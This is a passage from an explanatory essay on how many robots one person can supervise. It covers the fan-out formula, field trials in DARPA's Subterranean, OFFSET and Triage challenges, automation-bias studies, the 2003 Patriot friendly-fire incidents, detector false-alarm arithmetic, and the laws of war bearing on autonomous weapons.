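Fan-out is the number of robots one operator can keep usefully busy. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University proposed the measure in 2003. It depends on the neglect time, *NT*, which is how long a robot works well unattended, and the interaction time, *IT*, which is how long each intervention takes:

*FO* = *NT*/*IT* + 1

While one robot works alone for *NT* seconds, the operator can help *NT*/*IT* others, where *IT* is the number of seconds of help each one needs. Counting the first robot as well, one person can supervise *FO* = *NT*/*IT* + 1 robots, a number called the fan-out. If a robot works well for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of help, the operator can help four others in those 60 seconds, so *FO* = 60/15 + 1 = 5. If it works for 30 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help, *FO* = 30/30 + 1 = 2. Under pure remote control, the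 robot does nothing useful unattended, so *NT* is zero and the fan-out is 1.

Designers can increase fan-out by improving the interface as well as the robots' autonomy. In the first example, doubling the neglect time to 120 seconds gives a fan-out of 9, and so does halving the interaction time to 7.5 seconds. A clearer display or a quicker way to give orders can therefore increase fan-out as much as better navigation.

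In calm conditions the formula can give very large numbers. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot learning a task with a disk needed 21 seconds of help in 2,472 seconds of running, and one learning to handle a test tube needed 42 seconds in 1,365. By the formula, one person could supervise 118 robots of the first kind or 33 of the second. The paper makes a more modest estimate, that ten robots would take up between 8.5 and 31 per cent of one operator's time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages put no limit on how many robots might need help at once. The researchers tested one robot at a time, not a group.

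### What the formula leaves out

The formula is exact only if robots need help one at a time, on a regular schedule. If the five robots in the first example still average 60 seconds alone and 15 seconds of help, but both times vary at random (exponentially distributed, as queueing theory usually assumes), an average of 3.2 robots are working at any moment instead of four. A robot in trouble waits about 19 seconds on average for the operator. Three or more robots are stopped together 30 per cent of the time, yet the operator is idle 20 per cent of the time.

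The harm from waiting depends on where the robot is. A 19-second wait only delays a ground robot in an empty corridor, but a drone that hovers that long within sight of an enemy may be shot down.

The operator also has to work out what is going on each time they turn to another robot. If this takes 10 seconds, the interaction time in the first example rises from 15 to 25 seconds and the fan-out falls from 5 to 3.4, so the operator can manage only three robots. Robots that depend on one another are harder to supervise, because the operator cannot deal with them one by one. When two robots have to push a box together, steering them can take up all of a person's attention.

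Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, treat fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, as a limit that varies with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour, and consider a universal number impractical. Fan-out also depends on how good performance is defined. Under the fan-out formula, a robot that drives around without hitting anything counts as busy, even if nobody looks at its pictures.

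Wang, Lewis and Chien measured this last problem in a 2010 experiment, reported in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*. They had 30 pairs of people search a simulated office building for victims, each pair using 24 robots. Half of the pairs had to set every robot's route. In the other half, the robots planned their own routes, and people took over only to free a stuck robot.

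| Average per pair in 25 minutes | People set the routes | Robots set the routes |
|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 12.3 | 15.9 |
| Area explored (square metres) | 639 | 730 |
| Times a victim left a camera's view unmarked | 43 | 70 |

The pairs who set the routes themselves could not keep all their robots moving. On average, they gave about four robots no destination and directed about eight more only once, which left each person with roughly six robots in regular use. Automatic route planning kept the other robots moving too, and the pairs found more victims because the robots covered more ground. But the pairs also failed to notice victims on their screens 63 per cent more often. Once they had selected a robot to mark a victim, they took about 70 per cent longer to do the marking, perhaps because they had not sent the robot there and first had to find out where it was.

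### Search teams with and without an operator

The best field comparison of robots with and without a human operator comes from Australia. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the Subterranean Challenge, in which teams of robots searched tunnels, caves and underground city spaces for objects such as backpacks, drills and heated mannequins. A team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tied for the top score in the September 2021 final and came second on the tie-break. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) then used the team's robots to find out what the operator had contributed.

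The researchers began with the records of four hour-long runs in caves in Queensland. Over those four hours, the operators drove robots by hand for less than nine minutes, mostly to send them to unexplored areas. The robots detected 14 of the 16 objects that the team reported correctly, and the operators found the other two by studying the map. The researchers wondered whether the robots needed directing at all.

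The main experiment consisted of twelve 30-minute missions on an outdoor course with ramps, rocks, stairs, a dark tunnel and dead ends. The two operators were experts, each with about 100 hours of experience. In six missions they could redirect or drive the robots whenever they liked, and in the other six they could only watch and confirm what the robots had detected. Most missions used three robots, a mix of tracked vehicles and four-legged ones. Each mission had 16 objects to find, for a total of 96 in each mode.

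| Six missions in each mode | Operator could direct the robots | Robots directed themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered (square metres) | 17,714 | 15,937 |
| Distance travelled (metres) | 9,455 | 8,324 |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from a detection to the operator's look at it | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from that look to a scored report | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
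| Safety-related incidents | 2 | 3 |

With an operator in charge, the robots found 11 per cent more objects, covered 11 per cent more ground and travelled 14 per cent further than robots that directed themselves. Gains of this size would matter in a rescue, because the self-directed robots missed 15 objects and the others missed six. If the objects had been survivors, the robots with an operator in charge would have found nine more people.

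The operators made this difference with little direct driving. For 70 per cent of the mission time, the robots were in what the team called directed autonomy, in which the operator marks an area as a priority and the robots divide the work among themselves. They ran without any direction for another 12 per cent. The paper gives two inconsistent figures for direct driving: 1.25 per cent of mission time, and about two minutes per mission, which would be nearer 7 per cent.

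Much of the benefit of an operator's direction came in a few difficult places. On one course, the researchers narrowed a passage with an extra obstacle, and the self-directed robots failed to explore the area beyond it. In the paired mission, the operator got a robot through. Direction added little on easier ground, and in the last pair of missions the self-directed robots found all 16 objects about four minutes sooner than the operator-directed ones.

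Directing the robots slowed the operators' reports. The average time from a robot's first detection to a scored report was about 3 minutes 24 seconds when operators could direct the robots, and about 1 minute 39 seconds when they could not. One operator explained that once you take hold of the joystick, "you can't do anything else". Neither the rules nor the operators put much weight on speed here, but in a real rescue the delay would hold up digging.

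The missions without direction were not fully autonomous. The operator still rejected the software's many false detections, and a safety observer walked behind each robot with an emergency stop. The researchers had also placed the radio relays beforehand. Each operator directed a mission before watching the undirected one, so they had already seen the course when they confirmed the second set of detections. With two operators and six missions in each mode, a repeat could easily produce different percentages. The experiment is good evidence that a little well-placed direction helps three or four robots, but it does not show how many more the same person could have handled. One operator thought four would be the limit for a half-hour mission on a course of that size.

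### One commander and about a hundred robots

DARPA tested far larger groups in its OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme, in which teams used swarms of drones and ground robots to search mock towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, based on evidence from the programme's last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

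The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table. They chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, instead of steering the robots, and the software picked suitable robots nearby, planned their routes and sent replacements when batteries ran low. The commander could therefore direct many robots at once, whereas the formula assumes that the operator helps them one at a time. If one order to 30 robots takes 30 seconds to give, the interaction time is one second per robot.

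The commander wore sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm used these to estimate workload every five seconds. Over twelve shifts, it classified 377 of 12,181 usable estimates as overload, which is about 3 per cent, or roughly half an hour in 17 hours. The overload came in bursts and occurred in eight of the twelve shifts. On the day that senior visitors came to watch, the commander sent out as many robots as possible, and 16 per cent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload.

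The longest burst came the next day and lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, while the radio network was failing and the commander was trying to get orders through to a simulated swarm. Later in the same shift, in strong wind, drones of one model began falling out of the sky just after launch. Colleagues were asking the commander to recall the others, but the commander couldn't do so until the position data came back. A supervisor's workload tends to peak this way because whatever disables one robot, such as wind, jamming or a software fault, often disables many.

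Watching is most of what a swarm commander does, but the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload with a model made for a different task. Both commanders had helped to develop the system since 2017. The figure of 100 robots includes simulated ones. On the visitors' day, the team had 91 physical robots ready and got 74 of them moving in the first 35 minutes. The total passed 100 only after the team added 30 simulated robots. The largest deployment, with 140 physical robots in the launch area, had two commanders.

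The commander depended on spotters who watched for danger in the field, crews who changed batteries every 10 to 20 minutes of flight, and a colleague who ran the software that passed on the orders. Recognition was also easy, because printed square codes stood in for civilians, enemies and bombs. The exercise therefore shows that one trained person can assign work to about 100 robots, given a support crew and near-perfect recognition. In Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research*, Adams calls the work a first step towards getting more data and says it is not "a final solution".

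Perhaps the most useful finding is that commanders could manage many robots by delegating to the software, but the number became too large once they had to think about individual machines. One commander felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose the robots. In shifts that mixed real and simulated drones, the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could launch a real drone beside the safety crew.

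### Novices, experts and changing numbers

These field results come from 2021 software and four people who knew it very well. The software has presumably improved, since one of the Australian operators noticed large gains within a year, and longer neglect times would raise the fan-out. But human attention has not improved, and emergency services cannot staff every shift with the people who wrote the program. Studies published in 2026 examine who the operator is and how the task changes.

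In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels with the Australian team's software. In each recording, the robot eventually got stuck or went the wrong way. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by setting a new destination, and the researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much more of the tunnel the robot explored.

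The eleven novices stepped in significantly earlier than the eleven people with moderate experience and the five experts, who gave the robot time to free itself. After novices intervened, the robot did not cover significantly more ground on average than when left alone, but it did after the two more experienced groups intervened. In one of the tunnels, the robot did better without human help. Yet the novices who reported their confidence rated it 7 out of 10, about the same as the experts' 6.8, while the middle group rated theirs only 4.2.

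A novice who steps in early shortens the neglect time, which lowers the fan-out without any benefit. If a robot could run for 60 seconds but a nervous operator interrupts it after 30, and each intervention takes 15 seconds, the fan-out falls from 5 to 3. However, the participants had only one robot to watch and knew that something would go wrong. An operator with twenty robots may be more likely to step in too late than too early.

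The number of robots can also change during a mission, as some fail and others arrive. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. Accuracy fell when the number of drones rose by eight from one clip to the next, but changes of two or four had no clear effect. Participants also found a given number easier to watch when it followed a small increase. The task is artificial, since software could report a vanished drone, but the result suggests that an operator should receive additional robots a few at a time.

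### How supervision loses its grip

A supervisor who has little to do stops paying close attention. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, showed in the 1940s that people watching a dial for rare signals began to miss more of them within half an hour. More reliable automation makes the signals a supervisor must catch rarer. The Australian experts had only detections to confirm in the undirected missions, but one of them still sent several reports late after being "distracted by robots doing cool things".

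An attentive supervisor of many robots will also miss things while looking at other robots. Suppose a supervisor looks at each of 20 robots in turn for 3 seconds, so that each gets one look a minute, and a hole in the floor is visible for 6 seconds before one robot drives into it. The chance that the supervisor looks at that robot at any point during those 6 seconds is (6 + 3)/60, or 15 per cent. With two robots and 30 seconds for each, it is (6 + 30)/60, or 60 per cent. In both cases, a supervisor who could in principle stop the robot is on duty, but with 20 robots they would usually not see the hole before the robot drove into it.

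A supervisor can turn their attention to a robot that needs help more easily than they can understand its situation. Someone who has been driving the robot knows how it got into its position, which way it was turning and what it has already tried, but a supervisor has to reconstruct all this from the screen. A U.S. Air Force report on autonomy lists this loss of awareness among the known problems of automation, along with people's poorer performance when they have to take back control. It also warns that decision aids can make people slower without making them more accurate.

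Operators usually get control back at a bad moment, because the software hands over when it can no longer handle the situation. The robot has done the easy parts of the mission alone, so the operator has missed the chance to learn the surroundings. Murphy (2019) adds that lack of sleep, rusty skills, protective clothing and worry about the consequences all reduce how much an operator can handle, and disasters tend to involve all four.

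David Woods, an engineer who studies how people work with complex systems, drew on Robin Murphy's field experience to formulate what he called (Robin) Murphy's law of autonomy. The law says that robots in the field will always have less autonomy than their designers intended, and that this creates or worsens a shortage of ways to coordinate with the people responsible for handling the problem. *Envisioning human-robot coordination in future operations* (Woods, Tittle and colleagues, 2004) attributes this to developers underestimating how much coordination their machines will need, given that automation is brittle, follows instructions literally, and cannot adjust to the people it works with as well as they adjust to it.

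This "law" is a generalisation from cases, so a robot that performs as promised would be a counterexample. The Australian robots at times did better than their operators expected. The law is most useful as advice on staffing. If a team plans for one person to supervise 20 robots (a fan-out of 20) but that person can supervise only 5, the other 15 could be stuck in the rubble with nobody free to retrieve them.

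### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-known military failure of supervision involved crews who were each watching a single weapon, the American Patriot air-defence system. The Patriot detects and classifies objects in the sky and, in automatic mode, can fire at them unless the crew intervenes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing all three people aboard.

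The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry report, the system classified it as a radar-homing missile, apparently heading straight for the battery. The crew checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft and received none. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The inquiry found that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system but gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

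On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and that the crew received an order to make their launchers ready. Nobody ordered them to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

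In 2005, a Defense Science Board task force reviewing the Patriot's performance noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, which gave the units millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. If the chance of a fatal mistake is one in a million per encounter, three million encounters would produce three fatal mistakes on average. An error rate that looks negligible in a test can therefore lead to deaths over a long campaign or across a large fleet of robots.

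Both shootings had causes besides inattention. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, the battery had no working link to its headquarters, and the rules for classifying missiles were too broad. A more alert crew with the same screen might have fired too. But the crew was there to catch the machine's mistakes, and had neither the information nor the training to do it. There were also far more people per machine than swarm designers propose.

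### Following a machine that is wrong

People can also defer to a machine when they have good reason to doubt it. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) asked volunteers to follow a robot to a meeting room. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. The robot's lights now labelled it as an emergency guide, and it pointed to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door everyone had come in through.

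All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just seen it lose its way. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot either appeared to break down beforehand or pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit. Even when it pointed towards the dark room, most people did not leave the way they had come in.

The volunteers may have trusted the university more than the robot, since staff had told them to follow the robot, and some did not believe the fire was real. The result does not predict how a trained firefighter would act. But it is evidence against the hope that people will adjust their trust after watching a machine fail, because these volunteers had seen the robot fail only minutes earlier.

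Experiments with military decisions have had similar results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians and decided whether to fire from a simulated drone. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. The participants were not soldiers and no one could die, but the researchers had asked them to take the task seriously and most did.

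In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. On this evidence, giving troops a short introduction to a new system could make over-reliance worse.

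Deferring to a machine is sensible if it is usually right and the person is often wrong, but a supervisor who does so adds little protection. Two systems can therefore both have a human formally in charge and let through very different numbers of errors. If software makes 100 wrong decisions in 10,000, a supervisor who catches 80 per cent of them leaves 20, while one who nearly always agrees with the software and catches 10 per cent leaves 90.

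### Training, alerts and gradual handover

Defenders of supervised autonomy reply that these are faults of preparation and design. The Defense Science Board task force took this view of the Patriot and recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

There is some evidence that training helps. The experienced participants in the study by Jiang and colleagues chose better moments and better destinations than the novices, though the two groups may also have differed in other ways. After watching the robots work undirected, the Australian operators said they would interfere less in future, and one suggested starting every new operator with such a session. This would correct needless interference, but it could also teach over-reliance if trainees saw only successful runs. One remedy, based on the British inquiry's criticism, is to include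 false alarms and failures regularly in the exercises.

Alerts tell operators when a robot needs help, even if they are looking elsewhere. One Australian operator complained that he could learn of a motor fault only by checking on the robot and noticing that it had not moved. Most participants in the expertise study preferred to have alerts, especially the novices. However, the study did not test whether alerts improved the search, which would be stronger evidence than preference. Alerts also work only if the software can detect the problem. A stalled motor is easy to detect, but the drones that photographed the horizon after Hurricane Ian would have raised no alarm, because their software would have found no fault.

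False alerts use up the time that autonomy saves. If each of 20 robots raises a false alert every ten minutes and the operator needs 20 seconds to dismiss each one, dismissing them takes 40 seconds of every minute. The Australian team had this problem because its object detector had to be oversensitive to find anything in unfamiliar places. The team had the robots track each detection over time and send the operator far fewer candidates.

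Another remedy is to share the calls for help among several people. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) describes software that learns how well each operator handles different kinds of failure and assigns new ones accordingly. In a test with 20 people working in pairs on a nursing robot, it spread the recovery work between the two members of each pair. Three operators sharing 30 robots can handle calls that come close together better than three operators with ten robots each, because nobody sits idle while a colleague has a queue. But the operator who answers may never have seen that robot before.

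Operators working as a team finish faster when they sit together and share a display. Kenan and colleagues had eight pairs respond to a simulated nuclear accident, with one person flying a drone and the other driving a ground robot. Pairs took an average of 293 seconds when they sat together and shared a display, 352 seconds when they shared the display from separate rooms, and 385 seconds when they sat together but each saw only their own robot's camera.

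Gradual handover gives the returning operator time to understand the situation, but the time needed varies widely. In a driving simulator, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked drivers to take back control from an automated car with no emergency and no deadline, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A designer who allows for the average will leave the slowest drivers unprepared. At 1.5 metres per second, a ground robot travels almost 39 metres in 25.7 seconds.

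A ground robot can usually stop, and many drones can hover. A search robot can therefore halt at the edge of a difficult passage, show its supervisor the last half-minute of video and wait for instructions. This causes some delay, but it gives the supervisor time to understand the situation before taking over. Supervising many robots is therefore much more promising in rescue than in air defence. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and could not make the aircraft wait.

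## Recognising people and judging unforeseen situations

When there is no time to ask a person, a machine has to act on its own classification of what its sensors detect. Sceptics of autonomy object that machines don't recognise people and situations well enough to do this. The strength of this objection depends on how much harm a mistake would do and on how rarely the machine encounters the people it is looking for.

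### How rarity produces false alarms

Suppose that a town has 1,000 people and 20 of them are fighters. A detector catches 95 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 19 fighters and about 20 of the 980 civilians. Slightly more than half of the people it flags are civilians, even though both error rates seem low.

In general, if a share *p* of the people are fighters, and the detector flags a share *s* of the fighters and a share *f* of the civilians, the share of marked people who really are fighters is

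*p* × *s* ÷ [*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

The table keeps the detector the same and changes only the number of fighters.

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | Share of marked people who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98 per cent |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84 per cent |
| 20 | 19 | 20 | 49 per cent |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 9 per cent |

About half the people this detector marked as fighters in the town would not be fighters, even though an army that tested it on a trench line would think it excellent. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.02 per cent for 99 out of every 100 people marked in the town to be fighters.

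Now suppose that the detector scans 1,000 places in a collapsed district, 20 of which hold a survivor. Crews dig at the places it marks, about 39 in all, and find 19 of the 20 survivors. If each dig takes two hours, this takes about 78 hours, compared with 2,000 for digging everywhere. The 20 false alarms waste about 40 hours, which is worthwhile given the time saved overall. If soldiers fired at everyone the detector marked in the town, 20 false alarms would kill 20 civilians.

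False alarms still matter in rescue. A more sensitive setting might find all 20 survivors but also flag 10 per cent of the empty places. Digging at all 118 flagged places would take 236 hours of work. Ten crews would need about 24 hours instead of 8, and some survivors might die while crews dig in empty places. Rescuers should accept many false alarms to find one more person, but not an unlimited number.

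### How well robots find and assess casualties

The most demanding public test of these abilities is the DARPA Triage Challenge, a three-round competition that ended in November 2026. Triage means quickly sorting casualties by how urgently they need care. Teams sent drones and ground robots into mock disasters, with actors and manikins as the casualties.

Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, describes the scenario of the final, in which a tornado had just hit an open-air market and left 54 casualties. Some were trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, some were slumped in cars, and others were wandering about asking for help. RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won the $1.5 million grand prize with custom-built drones and three of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots.

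RoboScout won DARPA's triage competition by working with medics. According to DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*, teams first had to pass separate tests in which their machines were fully autonomous and teams lost points for false alarms. The machines then worked alongside medics, who treated the casualties. Half of the score for this part depended on how quickly and accurately the machines located and sorted people, and the rest on treatment and evacuation. Teams earned a bonus if their machines ran autonomously at least 60 per cent of the time.

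According to DARPA, the team DART won the tests for finding casualties, rapid triage and assessing injuries, while RoboScout won only the test for vital signs. Yet RoboScout saved the most lives in the exercise with medics, and DART came second. DART was therefore not the most useful team to the medics, despite having the best recognition in most of the separate tests. The prizes don't show how close the result was or how many casualties the machines missed.

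Conditions also affected the teams differently. In the 2025 round, DART scored 536 points at a mock plane crash and 192 at a night ambush, while UAS-DTU scored 109 at the crash and 278 at the ambush, according to DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*. A robot's score in one disaster is therefore a poor guide to its score in another, even when the same organisers design both.

Two teams have published detailed results for their machines. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) analyses how robots from Carnegie Mellon University assessed 20 casualties in the 2024 round. The robots had to report nine findings for each casualty, such as severe bleeding, a head wound or whether the person could speak, making 180 in total. Their separate detectors gave an answer for only 55 of these, and 25 were correct.

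The team then added a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that uses what the sensors detected to estimate what they missed. Three emergency-medicine experts supplied the rules. For example, if a camera detects an amputated leg, the network rates severe bleeding as very likely even when no detector has reported blood. The network raised the share of correct findings from 14 to 53 per cent. With it, the robots attempted 171 findings and got 96 right.

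Most of that gain came from answering more often, since accuracy on the findings the robots attempted rose only from 46 to 56 per cent. The detectors had reported nothing about head wounds, yet the network was right about them for 15 of the 19 casualties the robots located. It may have inferred this from other signs, but if most of the casualties had no head wound, always guessing "normal" would have done about as well. Such guesses help a medic who has no other information, provided the medic is told they are guesses.

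*A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) reports how three image-recognition methods performed on the University of Pennsylvania team's own test pictures. The table gives the best result for each finding.

| Finding | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Head injury | 83.5 per cent |
| Eyes open or closed | 80.6 per cent |
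| Torso injury | 74.6 per cent |
| Arm injury | 68.7 per cent |
| Leg injury | 64.2 per cent |
| Severe bleeding | 50.5 per cent |

The worst result was for severe bleeding, which can kill within minutes. It was no better than a coin toss if half the people in the pictures were bleeding. This weakness is hard to see in the competition's scores. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition*, a correct report on severe bleeding earned 4 points in 2025 and a wrong one lost 2, so a team that tossed a coin would gain an average of one point per casualty.

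Better software can solve only part of this problem, because cameras cannot show a wound that the casualty is lying on. In a video from Tech Briefs' *DARPA Pushes AI Into the Hardest Medical Decisions*, a speaker explains that a medic will often roll a person over and feel for blood on their back, but the robots do not.

Pulse readings were also misleading. The Pennsylvania team used a neural network to estimate heart rate from video. Its estimates often looked reasonable, but the team later found that they tended to fall between 72 and 78 beats per minute whatever the true rate. A person losing blood usually has a fast pulse, so this error would make some of the most urgent casualties look healthy. The team switched to radar, which fails when people move, so they had the robot ask people through a loudspeaker to keep still.

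The same team's rule for combining pictures shows how designers can adapt a detector to the harm its mistakes would do. The robot photographs each casualty from two angles and reports an injury if the software finds it in either picture. Suppose the software misses 20 per cent of injuries in each picture and wrongly reports 10 per cent of healthy body parts, and that its errors in the two pictures are independent. Accepting a detection in either picture cuts misses to 4 per cent but raises false alarms to 19 per cent. A weapon designer would want to require a detection in both pictures, which cuts false alarms to 1 per cent but raises misses to 36 per cent. In practice the errors are not independent, since a farmer's long-handled tool may look like a rifle from both sides, so a second picture protects civilians less than this calculation suggests.

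These results support sending robots ahead to find people and give medics a provisional order for visiting them, but not letting a robot decide that someone can go without a visit. The two papers describe equipment from 2024 and 2025, and neither compares its robots with medics, who also misjudge casualties in smoke and darkness. A robot that is right half the time could still help when no medic can reach the casualties for an hour.

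### Surprises and general-purpose models

Murphy's objection also concerns unforeseen situations. She told Demaitre in 2021, "At every single disaster, I've seen something that doesn't meet expectations." Bomb squads she worked with had robots whose tracks jammed on dirty clothes. An engineer can train a detector on thousands of pictures of rubble without thinking to include clothes. If each disaster contains something new, a good score on earlier disasters does not show that a robot can manage alone in the next.

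When she said this, a rescue robot's vision software could usually recognise only the categories its developers had trained it on. General-purpose models are less restricted. One of the Pennsylvania team's detectors looks for whatever a person describes in words, such as "wound" or "amputation". The team also uses a vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures, to describe each casualty and the surroundings so that rescuers can find the right person. An operator who hears that a survivor may be inside an overturned ice-cream van can ask the robot to look for one, even though it was not trained to recognise ice-cream vans.

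The small models that fit on the Pennsylvania robots did worse when given long instructions, so the researchers replaced these with short yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a head injury. This made the answers more reliable, but the designers still had to think of every question in advance. A casualty with chemical burns might get a "no" on every question.

Larger models can handle much more open-ended questions, but they need more computing power than a small robot carries. In 2024 the team ran a bigger model on a base station, where it took up to 30 seconds per casualty and became a bottleneck when several robots reported at once. The robot also needed a radio link to use this model, so it would have lost its best means of judging an unusual scene whenever it lost contact. The most capable models of 2026 are far better than either of the team's models, and computing power is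 hardly an obstacle for a drone with a good connection over a flooded town, though it remains one for a robot deep in a collapsed building.

Language models can also help decide what a team of robots does. Ravanbakhsh and Moradi (2026), in *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue*, tested such a system in a simulated disaster. A person tells the system in ordinary language, for example, that victims may be near the staircases or that the robots should avoid a chemical leak. The language model turns this into goals and roles for the drones and ground robots, and separately trained software controls their movements. The paper reports that victim rescue rates were 20 to 30 per cent higher, hazard avoidance was 31 per cent better, and the system adapted immediately when the person changed the instructions.

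This weakens Murphy's argument in one respect. A surprise no longer requires a new program, because a person who notices it can tell the robots about it in a sentence. But this arrangement relies on the person to notice the surprise. The simulation also contained only hazards its programmers had put there, so it was a poor test of surprises nobody had foreseen.

A language model can also gather evidence by talking to people. According to Maryland Today's *Robots to the Rescue*, RoboScout's robot dogs carry one that speaks with the injured, while other software weighs observations from the dogs and drones to assess each person. Conversation is unusually flexible in unforeseen situations because a casualty can mention, for example, that a child is trapped behind a wall. But it also creates new ways to misjudge people, since a deaf person, or someone who answers in a language the model handles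 badly, could appear confused or unresponsive.

Murphy's point is therefore weaker for recognition than it was in 2021. A current model can often name an object that no rescue engineer anticipated. It is less clear how reliably it can recognise that an object matters, or indicate when it cannot identify what is in view. Organisers could test this by placing several surprises in a mock disaster without telling the teams, then comparing how often the software and a person watching the same video flagged each one. The 2025 triage round did not test this, because DARPA told the teams in advance that fire, tremors and hazardous materials were out of scope.

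Rescuers would still need live pictures even if a robot got a perfect score, but robots that reliably flagged unexpected situations might let one person watch more robots.

### What the law requires before an attack

The laws of war require more than identifying an object. The main rules for attacks are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts its basic rules on protecting civilians as binding custom.

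The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and aim only at fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and an attacker who is in doubt about a person must treat them as a civilian. About half of the people marked by the detector in the town are civilians, so a mark leaves too much doubt to justify an attack, though it could justify a closer look.

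Under the rule of proportionality, even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Another rule forbids soldiers from attacking anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender, or who is too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as that person doesn't resume fighting or try to escape.

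Each rule combines recognition, which has an answer that someone could in principle check, with judgement about what the facts mean.

| Rule | Recognition | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Is the man carrying a rifle or a spade? | Is a villager who carries water to fighters taking a direct part in the fighting? |
| Proportionality | How many people are in the building, and how far will the blast reach? | Are three likely civilian deaths excessive for the sake of this radio mast today? |
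| Surrender | Are the hands raised? | Does the gesture mean surrender, or is the man waving to a comrade? |
| Injury | Is the woman on the ground bleeding and still? | Can she still fight? |

More pictures and better software should steadily improve the answers in the middle column. The answers in the right column depend on purposes, local customs and what the commander is trying to achieve. For example, the radio mast may matter little this week and a great deal on the eve of an offensive, but a drone's camera cannot detect the difference.

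The triage results are directly relevant to the last row, because a weapon that must spare wounded fighters has to make much the same assessment as a rescue robot. In the Carnegie Mellon trial, even with the network, the robots correctly judged whether a casualty could move normally in only 8 of 19 cases. Those robots were close to the casualties, who had no reason to deceive them. An attacking drone would have a few seconds and a worse view, and its target would sometimes be pretending to be dead. Research on battlefield triage has so far kept people involved. *ATRACT* (2026) describes drones that sort injuries into low, mild and severe in contested areas, with a person overseeing the output.

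Commanders can make some of the judgements before launch. They might limit an attack to warships in an empty stretch of sea, where there is almost nobody to mistake for a fighter and little risk of civilian harm. They might also set the software to break off the attack if it counts more than a certain number of people nearby. These limits work as long as the situation resembles what the commander expected. If a bus stops beside the target and the software counts one vehicle instead of forty passengers, the limit on people nearby won't protect them.

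### Arkin's case for machines without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accepts that machines will make mistakes. He argues in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that they could still obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

Arkin's first reason is that robots are expendable. A soldier who sees a figure reach into a coat may shoot, because waiting could be fatal. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire until it is surer of the target, even if that means losing the robot. Arkin also expects that robots will have sensors better than human eyes and will combine information from many sources faster than a person can.

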